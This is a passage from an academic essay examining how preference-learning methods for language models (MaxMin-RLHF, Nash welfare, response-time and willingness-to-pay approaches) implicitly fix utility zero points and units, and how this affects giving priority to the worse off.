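The same calculation with pairs of questions gives the average product of any two weights, and therefore the variance of people's utilities for any response. Two comparisons per person are enough to identify the whole distribution of types, meaning that no two distributions would produce the same answers. Estimating the distribution's finer details this way takes more people, though. One comparison per person cannot identify the distribution, because people with exactly opposite types always cancel out. According to Halpern and colleagues, *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) reaches similar conclusions for annotators whose random errors follow the Bradley–Terry model.

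One comparison per person reveals the average here because Ge and colleagues exclude, by assumption, minorities like the one in the split population, which had ten times as much at stake and made pooled choices misleading. They scale each person's weights so that the squares add up to 1. If the features vary equally in every direction, this gives everyone's utilities the same variance, as the equal-variance normalisation does. The common unit comes from that scaling rule, and a second comparison doesn't test it.

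The zero also comes from an assumption that a response whose features are all zero has a utility of zero for everyone. Suppose Ann's weights are 0.8 and 0.6, Ben's are 0.6 and 0.8, and a response has features (1, 1). Both people get a utility of 1.4. Then suppose the software that describes responses adds 5 to every response's first feature and subtracts 5 from its second. The differences between responses stay the same, so nobody's choices change. But the response's features are now (6, −4), which gives Ann 2.4 and Ben 0.4. The features of real responses come from a language model's internal representation, and nothing about that representation makes its origin equally good for everyone.

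One goal that Ge and colleagues consider is average utility minus a multiple of its standard deviation. This rule penalises inequality but isn't prioritarian. Suppose 100 people each have a utility of 2, and one of them gains 10. The average rises to 2.1, but the standard deviation rises from 0 to about 1. If the multiple is one half, the score falls from 2 to 1.6, although nobody has lost anything. Taking the gain away would raise the score again, so levelling down counts as an improvement under this rule.

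Developers often discard annotators' identities, but two answers are useful only if we know that the same person gave both. Developers could also let annotators answer "no preference". *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) asks whether disagreement in annotation data reflects lasting differences between people or indifference that forced choices hide. The extra option would help to distinguish the two, but it wouldn't show whether an indifferent person was well off.

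### The best of three

Engineers can also learn more by showing each person three responses at once. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) assumes that people's utilities for a set of responses follow a joint normal distribution, so someone who likes one response may also tend to like another.

Suppose people on average like three poems equally, so each poem wins half of its comparisons with either of the others. If people's tastes for the three are unrelated and vary equally, each poem is the favourite of a third of the population. But if two of the poems are nearly identical, about half the people will prefer the third, and about a quarter will prefer each of the similar two. Pairwise comparisons give the same results in both cases. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that choices from sets of three identify all the averages and correlations,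 and that choices from pairs never do when there are at least three items. They also provide an efficient way to estimate these averages and correlations.

This holds only after subtracting each person's average utility and fixing the total variance. If Ann would be miserable with any of the poems and Ben would be happy with any of them, the subtraction removes that difference. The difference doesn't affect their choices, so no amount of choice data could restore it.

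The assumption that utilities are normally distributed also determines how strong different people's preferences are relative to one another. If we multiplied one group's utilities by 100, its members would still choose the same poems, but the population's utilities would no longer be normally distributed. The assumption therefore rules out this rescaling, but the choices provide no evidence against it.

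### Response times

People usually decide faster when one option seems much better to them. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses this to learn about the strength of preferences from people who each answer only one question.

Psychologists and neuroscientists widely use the drift-diffusion model for quick decisions. When a person chooses between options y and z, evidence accumulates as a random walk that starts at zero. Its average speed, or drift, is v, the person's utility for y minus their utility for z. The person picks y when the walk reaches a threshold b, and z when it reaches −b. The chance of picking y is 1/(1 + e^(−2bv)), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with β equal to 2b.

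The average time to a decision is (b/v) × tanh(bv), where tanh is a curve that flattens out at 1. If b is 0.5, someone with a v of 10 picks y almost every time and takes 0.05 units of time on average. Doubling v barely changes their choices but halves their average time, so response times can still help estimate v when choices are too predictable to be useful.

They would have distinguished the split population, with its strongly opposed minority, from the united one, even though y won equally often in both. The table shows the average times the model predicts when b is 0.5.

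| Population | Average time of those who pick y | Average time of those who pick z |
|---|---|---|
| Split | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| United | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Echenique and colleagues turn each answer into an estimate of v by giving it a weight that depends on how long it took. With b at 0.5, an answer that takes 0.05 counts for about 8, and one that takes 0.25 counts for about 0.3. Answers for z get a minus sign. Each estimate is very noisy, but its expected value is exactly v, whatever v is, so averaging the estimates from many strangers gives their average utility difference. They also prove that we can estimate b from how often very fast answers occur in the same data.

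The method was tested on simulated data and on data from a 2019 experiment in which people chose between smaller sums of money soon and larger sums later. It did as well as a version that knew the true threshold, while a method that used only choices had an error that more data could not remove. The results are encouraging, but the real choices were about money rather than long passages of text, and standard data sets for language models don't yet record response times.

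The method assumes that everyone has the same threshold, which Echenique and colleagues acknowledge is equivalent to giving everyone the same β. Suppose Ann and Ben both prefer y by 1, but her threshold is 1 and his is 2 because he is more careful. Ann takes 0.76 units of time on average and Ben takes 1.93. An engineer who judged by speed would conclude that Ben cared less. The engineer would make the same mistake about someone who answers more slowly because they are reading the responses in their second language, unless reading time could be separated from deciding time.

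If Ann and Ben each answered many questions, we could estimate a separate threshold for each. But the model also sets the randomness of everyone's walk to 1. If Ben's drift, threshold and randomness were all 100 times as large as Ann's, his walk would be a magnified copy of hers and would reach its threshold at the same moments, so their choices and response times would be identical. Response times therefore measure the strength of a person's preference relative to the noise in their own decisions. Treating one unit of noise as equally important for everyone is a moral or psychological assumption, much like counting everyone's just-noticeable differences equally.

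Echenique and colleagues present response times as the measure of preference intensity that a utilitarian needs to avoid Arrow's theorem. They are right if we accept their assumption that everyone has the same decision threshold and noise. A prioritarian would also need to know each person's level of utility, which we can't infer from response times because a quick choice of y over z looks the same whether the person is destitute or rich.

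### Willingness to pay

Money seems to be a unit that everyone already shares. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, asked five annotators how much they would pay to replace one response with a better one, and collected over 25,000 judgments. The payments were hypothetical. Replacing an error message with a real answer about data structures was worth 6.34 on the paper's scale, while replacing an explanation of "nuclear family" with a slightly fuller one was worth 0.13.

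They argue that developers cannot learn from ordinary comparisons which improvements matter most. Suppose one model corrects a dangerous medical error and another fixes two spelling mistakes on different prompts. The second model wins two comparisons to one, although most people would prefer the first. The Bradley–Terry model doesn't solve this, because nearly everyone would choose the corrected version in both the medical and spelling cases, so the improvements get similar scores.

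Whitfill and Slocum trained models on the amounts and compared them with models trained on choices alone. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the language model without first fitting a separate reward model. In one test, annotators chose between two models that differed on only three prompts, and the experimenters checked which method favoured the annotator's choice. The other rows come from full training runs.

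| Measure (per cent) | Choices only | Willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the better of two models | 83.3 | 90.3 |
| Produces the preferred response | 51.1 | 51.6 |
| Same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Same, weighted by importance as judged by another AI model | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Same, where responses differ only in style | 66.7 | 55.6 |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard test | 3.8 | 5.9 |

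The method produced the preferred response about as often as before, but did better on important cases and worse on style. Giving an amount took annotators only about 6 to 10 per cent longer than choosing. So the amounts seem to contain information about the relative sizes of one person's gains, at least if each extra dollar is worth the same to that person, as Whitfill and Slocum assume.

Comparing the amounts different people would pay requires assuming that a dollar is worth the same to everyone, which is much less plausible. Suppose Ann earns $10,000 a year and Ben earns $100,000. Ann would pay $8 for one improvement and Ben would pay $50 for another, and the developer can make only one of them. Adding up dollars gives more weight to people who can afford to pay more, and here it favours Ben. But if well-being rises with the logarithm of income, a dollar is worth ten times as much to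 Ann, so her $8 is worth as much to her as $80 is to Ben, and her improvement does more good. Even a utilitarian, who gives Ann no priority for being poor, should then choose it.

Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's amounts by that annotator's standard deviation. If Ben's amounts were ten times Ann's only because he was richer, this would remove his advantage. But suppose they have equal incomes, and Ben offers more because he asks the system about his heart medicine while Ann asks about films. Dividing would then hide a real difference in what they have at stake.

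They justify the division by proving that multiplying a reward function by a positive constant doesn't change the preferences it represents. But that holds only for one person's function on its own, not for a sum of several people's. Their project partly avoids this objection, because they say they are trying to satisfy the developer's preferences rather than combine those of many people. It still applies to anyone who uses the same numbers to weigh users against one another.

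Willingness to pay also measures changes, so it provides no zero point. Equivalent income uses money to measure levels, but it also needs facts about people's circumstances and a choice of reference conditions.

### Ratings of strength

Instead of using money, developers could ask annotators whether they prefer a response slightly or strongly. Ge and colleagues note that many data sets already include such labels. They prove that asking each person one such question can identify the whole distribution of types, for almost any threshold between slight and strong. In the example of detail and warmth, half of the detail population would strongly prefer a more detailed response, while nobody in the warmth population would.

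The proof requires people's utilities to share a unit already, and everyone to use the same threshold for calling a preference strong. If Ann says "strongly" whenever she has a preference and Ben says it only in emergencies, the method will treat Ann's preferences as stronger. Whitfill and Slocum add that the numbers on a five-point scale may not be evenly spaced, so a 5 may not mean five times as much as a 1.

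Features of the responses can also distort the scale that engineers fit to such data. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) shows that differences in response length can affect a fitted scale even when the strength of preference stays the same. An engineer who read that scale as a measure of how much annotators cared could therefore mistake an effect of length for a difference in strength of preference.

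### Ratings of well-being

All the evidence so far concerns gains and losses. To learn about levels, engineers could ask people how satisfied they are with their lives on a scale from 0 to 10. If Ann answers 4 and Ben answers 7, this seems to be direct evidence that she is worse off.

Even if everyone uses the scale in the same way, the steps on it may be unequal. Suppose everyone in one town answers 6, while half the people in another answer 3 and half answer 8. The first town has the higher average answer, 6 to 5.5. But if the steps get larger towards the top, so that well-being is the square of the answer, average well-being is 36 in the first town and 36.5 in the second. A prioritarian could still tell who was worse off, since a lower answer would always mean a lower level of well-being. But Pigou–Dalton also requires us to compare the sizes of gains, which we can't do from the answers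 alone.

If people use the scale differently, we can't be sure from their ratings even who is worse off. One test is to ask everyone to rate the same described lives, a method that survey researchers call anchoring vignettes. Suppose Ann rates two described lives at 3 and 7, and Ben rates them at 5 and 9. Ann rates her own life at 4, and Ben rates his at 5. Her ratings seem to run 2 points lower than his, so her 4 corresponds to a 6 on his scale, and Ben is worse off.

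This correction assumes that both people think the described lives are equally good. Adler's reference lives required the same assumption. If the lives are lonely and Ann minds loneliness more than Ben does, her lower ratings may reflect her values rather than how she uses numbers. Researchers could check this by also asking people to rate things with a known answer, such as how dark a patch of grey is. If Ann also rated the greys about 2 points below Ben, the gap would probably come from how she uses numbers, which would be a reason to correct the ratings rather than compare them raw. If Ann and Ben agreed about the greys but differed about the lives, the correction would be much harder to justify.

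Behaviour could also help test whether a rating means the same thing in different groups. If people who rated their jobs at 3 resigned equally often in every group, that would be some evidence that it does. If one group resigned twice as often, the scales might differ, but so might the groups' savings and chances of finding other work. A poor worker may stay in a job that makes her miserable because she can't afford to leave. To avoid mistaking this for contentment, researchers would have to compare people with similar savings and job prospects.

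Agreement on all these tests would support a common scale but not prove that one exists. Ann and Ben might each use 0 for the worst they could feel and 10 for the best, even though Ben's feelings range much more widely. Each would then have applied zero–one scaling to their own feelings before answering. A follower of Robbins would say that we can never rule this out. A prioritarian can reply that people with similar bodies who react similarly to pain and loss probably have broadly similar ranges of feeling. This inference is reasonable for most pairs of people, but weaker for someone whose illness has dulled their responses.

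An isoelastic rule also requires a zero point, which may not be the bottom of the rating scale. Researchers could ask people what rating they would give a neutral life, but a survey cannot establish whether that rating is the right zero for setting priorities.

An AI system would also have to connect ratings of whole lives to the options it can choose between. One answer from a chatbot usually changes a person's life satisfaction too little for a survey to detect. Engineers might use ratings to estimate who is badly off, and use willingness to pay to estimate how much each person would gain. They would then need to know how many points on the satisfaction scale a dollar is worth to Ann and to Ben.

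## What priority weighting does inside a value-learning objective

Several research systems already give extra weight to low scores, although their designers had little evidence of who is worse off. The designers obtain a score for each person or group and combine the scores with a rule such as the minimum or the Nash product. Every such rule needs a zero point and a unit for the scores. Some designers chose these, while in other systems they are a side effect of training.

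### Statements that a group can agree on

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues built an early system of this kind at DeepMind, described in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022). People in the UK, in groups of four or five, each wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the speed limit. A 70-billion-parameter language model used the opinions to draft 16 statements that the group might accept. A reward model predicted how strongly each person would agree with each draft, and the system picked the draft with the highest welfare under an isoelastic rule. By changing one parameter, the researchers could shift the rule from ranking drafts by the group's average predicted agreement to ranking them by the lowest.

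The researchers assume, for simplicity, that preferences are "cardinal and comparable between participants", which is a large assumption given their training method. Participants rated six statements from 1 to 7, but the reward model was trained only to predict which of two statements the same person had rated higher. Adding 5 to every score the model gives for one person's opinion would change none of those predictions. Using a single network for everyone may keep the zero points of participants' scores roughly aligned, but the training doesn't check this. The minimum rule depends on that alignment because it has to identify whoever agrees least. The scores' common unit comes from using one logistic curve for all participants.

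The researchers also asked people to rate each statement twice and discarded the ratings of those whose two answers differed too much. This removed about a third of the participants from the training data, so their ratings had no influence on the reward model.

The version that maximised average agreement worked well. Participants preferred its statements to their favourite opinion from another group member 65 per cent of the time. On questions that had divided the group, 41 per cent of rounds produced a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with. When the researchers silently left out someone's opinion, that person's agreement was about half a point lower, so the statements reflected the particular group's opinions.

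Changing the welfare rule made no reliable difference to the average or lowest rating. Bakker and colleagues suggest that the statements with the highest average already accommodated minorities. But the 16 drafts from one model may have been too similar for the rule to matter, or the minimum rule may have protected the wrong person because people's zero points were not aligned. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, so it is weak evidence about whether priority weighting helps dissenters.

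### Maximising the lowest group score

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) apply the minimum rule to groups of users. They prove that a single reward model fitted to everyone's comparisons must misrepresent a group with distinctive preferences, and that the lower bound on this error grows as the group's share of the data shrinks.

Their alternative first sorts users into a fixed number of groups. An algorithm assigns each user to the group whose reward model gives the user's recorded choices the highest probability, refits each group's reward model to its members' choices, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. The system then trains the language model in small steps. At each step, it calculates every group's average score under the model's current behaviour and adjusts the model to raise the lowest score, with the usual penalty for moving too far from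 the starting model.

The first test used film reviews written by GPT-2, a small language model. In the artificial data, 80 per cent of users preferred positive reviews and 20 per cent preferred short ones. A single reward model led to positive but long reviews, while the max–min method produced reviews that were both positive and short.

A larger test used Tulu2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 simulated the users and judged the results. After four rounds, the sorting algorithm had placed every user in the correct group. The table shows how often each trained model's answers beat the original model's on one of three data sets.

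| Training method | First group (per cent) | Second group (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Max–min | 57.5 | 60.0 |
| One reward model, groups of equal size | 56.0 | 52.0 |
| One reward model, first group ten times as large | 55.1 | 45.1 |

The researchers learned the max–min reward models from groups of equal size, so the second row is the fairest comparison. Max–min did better for both groups in that row and on the other two data sets, where it led by about 1 to 3 points. These differences are small for a test with only 50 prompts.

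This method does not set a common zero point for the groups' scores. Suppose one group's scores were 10 higher than the other's for every possible answer. The reward models would predict the same choices as they would without this gap, but the lower-scoring group would have the lowest average at almost every step, so the system would train the language model almost entirely for that group. The unit of the scores comes from using the same logistic curve for every group, and the algorithm has no step that puts the groups' scores on a common scale.

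The film reviews turned out well partly because a review can be both positive and short, so the system could raise one group's score without lowering the other's. It therefore didn't matter much which group the system treated as worse off, but it matters more when the groups want incompatible things.

### Two groups with equal stakes

Suppose group A prefers Y and group B prefers X, and each person would gain 1 unit of well-being from getting their way. Members of B answer more consistently, with a β of 3 in the Bradley–Terry model compared with 1 for members of A. Members of A therefore pick Y 73 per cent of the time, and members of B pick X 95 per cent of the time. An engineer who assumes that β is 1 for everyone will infer that members of A would gain 1 unit and members of B would gain 3.

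The engineer must still choose a zero for each group. The table shows three possible choices. A language model can give different answers on different occasions, so the last column shows how often the system would choose X under max–min if it could mix the options.

| Each group's zero | A's scores for X and Y | B's scores for X and Y | Max–min with one option | Share of X in a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
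| Its worst option | 0 and 1 | 3 and 0 | tie | 25 per cent |
| Its average | −0.5 and 0.5 | 1.5 and −1.5 | X | 50 per cent |
| Its best option | −1 and 0 | 0 and −3 | X | 75 per cent |

If the engineer knew the true stakes, both gaps would be 1. Max–min would then produce a tie and an equal mixture, regardless of where the zero was.

If we use the learned gaps and set each group's average score to zero, the lowest score is −0.5 in X and −1.5 in Y, so max–min picks X. It treats B in Y as worse off than A in X, although each group loses the same amount by not getting its way. If we instead set each group's worst option to zero, the lowest score is 0 in both options and max–min ranks them equally, but the sum of square roots still picks X, by 1.73 to 1. In both cases the priority rule helps B because its members are more decisive.

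Mixtures can produce the opposite error. If the system chooses X a fraction p of the time and each group's worst option is set at zero, A's average score is 1 − p and B's is 3p. Max–min makes these equal, so p is one quarter. B's larger numbers make it look easy to satisfy, so the system chooses A's preferred option three quarters of the time. Setting each group's best option at zero reverses the advantage. The same choices and the same rule can therefore favour either group, depending on where zero is set, which can't be inferred from the choices.

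This also gives people a reason to answer dishonestly. With the worst option set at zero, if members of A picked Y only 62 per cent of the time, as if they barely cared, their learned gap would fall to 0.5 and the share of Y in the mixture would rise from 75 to about 86 per cent.

Maximizing the Nash product of the groups' gains over their worst options avoids this problem. The product is (1 − p) × 3p when B's gap is 3 and (1 − p) × p when it is 1, and both are highest when p is one half. But the result would also be one half if B really did have three times as much at stake, and the product still doesn't show which group is worse off.

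### A constant that sets the zero

Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, state their choice of zero openly. They study systems that serve several parties, each a person or a group, when the data show which party made each comparison. Party m's reward for a response y is

θₘ · φ(y) + C₀,

where φ(y) lists the response's features, θₘ lists how much the party values each feature, and C₀ is a constant large enough to make every reward positive. The constant cancels from every comparison, so the data contain no information about it. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that a different C₀ may make a different policy best, and that their guarantees hold only for the value they have fixed.

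In one example, one party values three options at 1, ½ and 0, and another values them at 0, ½ and 1. A reward model fitted to pooled comparisons can't distinguish the three, but the Nash product and max–min both select the middle option as a compromise.

The constant makes no difference in this example because all three options have the same total. Suppose instead that the compromise is worth only 0.4 to each party. Its Nash product is then (C₀ + 0.4)², while the product for either of the other options is C₀(C₀ + 1), so the compromise wins only if C₀ is below 0.8. As C₀ grows, the Nash product ranks options more like the plain sum does, because the logarithm is nearly straight far from zero. An engineer who chose a large constant to avoid negative numbers would therefore remove most of the priority that the rule was supposed to give to the worse off.

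Max–min depends on assuming that a response whose features are all zero is equally good for everyone, though adding the same constant to every party's rewards doesn't affect it. The common unit for rewards comes from assuming that every party's choices follow the same logistic curve.

Zhong and colleagues learn all the parties' rewards together. They assume that a few underlying directions explain everything the parties value, so comparisons from one party help to estimate the rewards of another. To allow for uncertainty, they construct for each party a set of rewards that fit its data reasonably well, and they judge every policy by the least favourable rewards in those sets. This stops the system from relying on optimistic guesses about options that few people have compared. However, if one party's data provide little information about the available options, its worst-case score will be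 lower, and a priority rule may favour that party only because the engineers know less about it.

Zhong and colleagues describe later extensions of this framework. Lee and colleagues (2026) let people's preferences vary with context instead of sorting them into fixed parties. Xiong and Singh (2025) optimise non-linear welfare rules more efficiently, and Wang and colleagues (2025) combine policies already trained for different preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues (2025) show that people may gain by misreporting their preferences to such systems, including the cautious version that Zhong and colleagues proposed. None of these extensions, as Zhong and colleagues describe them, supplies the missing zero point.

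### Rewards supplied by the designer

In ordinary reinforcement learning the designer supplies the rewards, so their scale doesn't have to come from people's choices. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical delivery company whose system maximises total deliveries, and so concentrates on areas that are easy to reach and neglects the rest. When engineers increase the rewards for the neglected areas, the system neglects others instead.

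Fan and colleagues keep a separate reward for each customer and maximise Nash welfare, the geometric mean of the customers' totals. One advantage they mention is that nobody has to tune the relative scales of the rewards. This is true of the units, but the result still depends on where each reward's zero is set. In the delivery example, the obvious zero is no deliveries. But as with a disagreement point, the totals then measure only what each customer has gained, not how well off they are.

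The rule can be applied to each user's expected utility or to the utilities in each possible outcome. Suppose one policy gives two users either (1, 0) or (0, 1), each with a 50 per cent chance, and another gives them 0.49 each for certain. Under the first policy, each user expects 0.5, so the geometric mean of their expectations is 0.5, but the geometric mean in either outcome is 0. Fan and colleagues maximise the expected geometric mean, which is 0 under the first policy and 0.49 under the second, so they choose the second. This is the rule based on equally distributed equivalents, with the logarithm as g.

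Priority weighting can make the best action depend on what each person has already received. An assistant that buys desserts for a household, for example, should consider whose favourite it bought last week. Fan and colleagues' algorithm, Welfare Q-Learning, keeps a running total of each user's rewards and chooses the action with the highest estimated welfare, counting both past and future rewards. In two simulated environments, it did better than methods that maximised a weighted sum or ignored past rewards.

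The rule is also hard to compute. Fan and colleagues show this with a task in which a system receives items one at a time and must give each to one of several people. Maximising Nash welfare then means finding the best division of indivisible goods. Computer scientists have shown that, under a standard assumption about computation, no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best division in every case. Maximising the Nash welfare of people's expected rewards is much easier, but it would allow the coin toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1).

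*Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal and Gan, 2023) defends the Nash product by proving that it alone satisfies four axioms. Three are versions of the Pareto principle, impartiality and continuity. The fourth requires the ranking of two policies to depend only on the ratio of each person's value under one policy to their value under the other.

The ratio axiom requires a meaningful zero. Mandal and Gan base theirs on the assumption that every reward is between 0 and 1 at each step, but this assumption, like Berdoz and Wattenhofer's range, doesn't determine the zero. Halving every reward and adding 0.5 keeps the rewards between 0 and 1 and changes nobody's preferences, but it can change which policy has the highest product.

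The Nash product may also do little for the worst-off person. Mandal and Gan prove that it gives everyone at least 1/n of what they would get from the best max–min policy, where n is the number of people, and that no better guarantee is possible. With a hundred people, the guarantee is only 1 per cent. The Nash product is harder to learn, too. The proven upper limit on its losses during learning grows exponentially with the number of people, while the limits for max–min and rank-weighted rules do not. Part of that growth comes from measuring losses in the product itself, which can be as large as 10ⁿ in a ten-step task.

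### Which rule people prefer

Designers could also ask people which rule they find fair. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) told participants that a health department was considering three proposals affecting three groups of equal size. The proposals would shorten waits or journeys for appointments, lower the cost of a visit, or lengthen people's lives. Participants chose the "best compromise".

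In one scenario, the proposals would lower the cost of a visit for the three groups by the following amounts in dollars.

| Proposal | Gains | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51, 1, 1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | 1, 101, 101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | 51, 51, 51 | 153 | 132,651 |

Proposal two has the highest sum, and proposal three has the highest product. For cases like this, where the two rules select different proposals, the experimenters collected 216 answers under each of four conditions. When participants saw charts, between 145 and 165 answers matched the product and between 24 and 38 matched the sum. When they saw only numbers, 116 matched the product and 37 matched the sum. Participants also preferred the product's choice to the minimum rule's when those two differed.

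People seem to have found the bare numbers difficult. When the sum and the product favoured the same option, only 56 of 132 answers without charts matched it, compared with 44 expected from guessing. With charts, 85 to 100 did. The preference for the product appeared with every kind of chart, including one designed to make the sum easy to see, so the charts alone probably don't explain it.

GPT-4 favoured the product more strongly than people did, but it was less reliable when the two rules agreed. In scenarios like the one in the table, it chose their shared answer more often than chance only when the prompt described the steps for calculating the product. Smaller models did worse. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may answer differently.

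The study supports using the product only when people's numbers are already comparable. It measured outcomes in dollars, days or years on the same scale for every group, so participants never had to decide how one group's unit related to another's. The experimenters also set the zero point by describing gains and putting the disagreement point at 1. If we measured from a zero 100 units lower, proposal two would become (101, 201, 201) and proposal three would become (151, 151, 151), and the product would favour proposal two. Participants who chose proposal three may simply have wanted everyone to gain equally, and the word "compromise" may have encouraged this. They didn't know which group was worse off initially, so their answers aren't evidence that they would give priority to the worse off. All participants were adults in the United States.

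Moore and colleagues then checked how often the two rules disagree in three existing data sets about values and moral choices. The rules disagreed in 1,521 of 98,694 cases, 89 of 12,600 and 3 of 291, or between 0.7 and 1.5 per cent. (Their table gives 15 per cent for the first data set, which doesn't match the counts.) In scenarios with randomly generated numbers, the rules disagreed in about 17 per cent of cases. How much the choice of rule matters therefore depends heavily on the decisions a system faces.

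### Options for designers

The easiest improvement is to state the normalisation. Engineers who publish a max–min or Nash objective could say what scores zero for each person, what makes one person's unit equal to another's, and whether they assume that everyone answers equally consistently. Zhong and colleagues do part of this when they explain the role of C₀. Stating these assumptions would let critics see that the two-group result depends on an assumption about β. But stating a scale doesn't justify it, and engineers may find that they have no reason for the one they used.

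Engineers could also test the policy under other scales. In the two-group example, they might let B's gap be anything from 1 to 3 and try all three zeros. The share of X in the max–min mixture would then range from 25 to 75 per cent, so the data don't support any particular share. A result that barely changed would be more reassuring. Distortion, as Halpern and colleagues define it, is already a worst case of this kind, and engineers could extend the idea to a prioritarian objective.

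Testing takes a lot of compute if each new scale requires retraining a large language model. It takes much less for a system like the one Bakker and colleagues built, which generates a set of candidates and then picks one, because engineers can keep the candidates and repeat only the selection. They must also decide which range of scales is plausible. The test will miss the real error if the range is too narrow, and almost every policy will fail if it is too wide.

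Engineers could also put bounds on the weights, as in Sen's model of partial comparability. Suppose they think one unit of B's learned score is worth between 0.25 and 1 unit of A's. If the system chooses X instead of Y, B gains 3 units, worth between 0.75 and 3 of A's, and A loses 1. The plain sum could favour either option, so the system needs a default, which will also benefit someone. A prioritarian would need bounds on how A's and B's levels compare as well.

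The most direct way to favour the worse off is to identify them by facts other than learned utility, such as income, health or housing. Mandal and Gan mention systems that distribute vaccines, where some people are vulnerable and need help urgently. Planners can often tell who they are from age or medical records, without learning anyone's reward function. Learned utilities would then be needed only for the size of each person's gain. For a small change, the prioritarian value is approximately

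g′(w₁) × (gain to person 1) + g′(w₂) × (gain to person 2) + …,

where g′(w) is the weight of a small gain at well-being level w. The engineers would estimate each w from the facts and each gain from people's choices.

Suppose members of A earn $10,000 a year and members of B earn $40,000, and the engineers use income as the measure of well-being with a logarithmic g. A's gains then get four times the weight of B's. Y scores 4 whether the system uses the learned gaps or the true ones, while X scores 3 with the learned gaps and 1 with the true gaps. The system therefore chooses Y in both cases, despite the mistake about how consistently B answers. An error of more than fourfold would change its choice to X, because the gains still need a common unit.

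This option requires personal information that people may not want to share, and some could misstate it to get priority. Any list of facts will also miss some kinds of hardship. If Ben is rich but in constant pain, a system that uses only income will give him too little weight. Someone must choose the facts and decide how much each one counts, which raises the same questions as Adler's reference lives and equivalent income.

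The formula is also accurate only for small changes. It would work reasonably well for most chatbot answers, which affect people's lives very little. It would work less well for a system that allocates housing, because moving Ann off the street would greatly improve her life, and each further gain to her should count for less than the one before.
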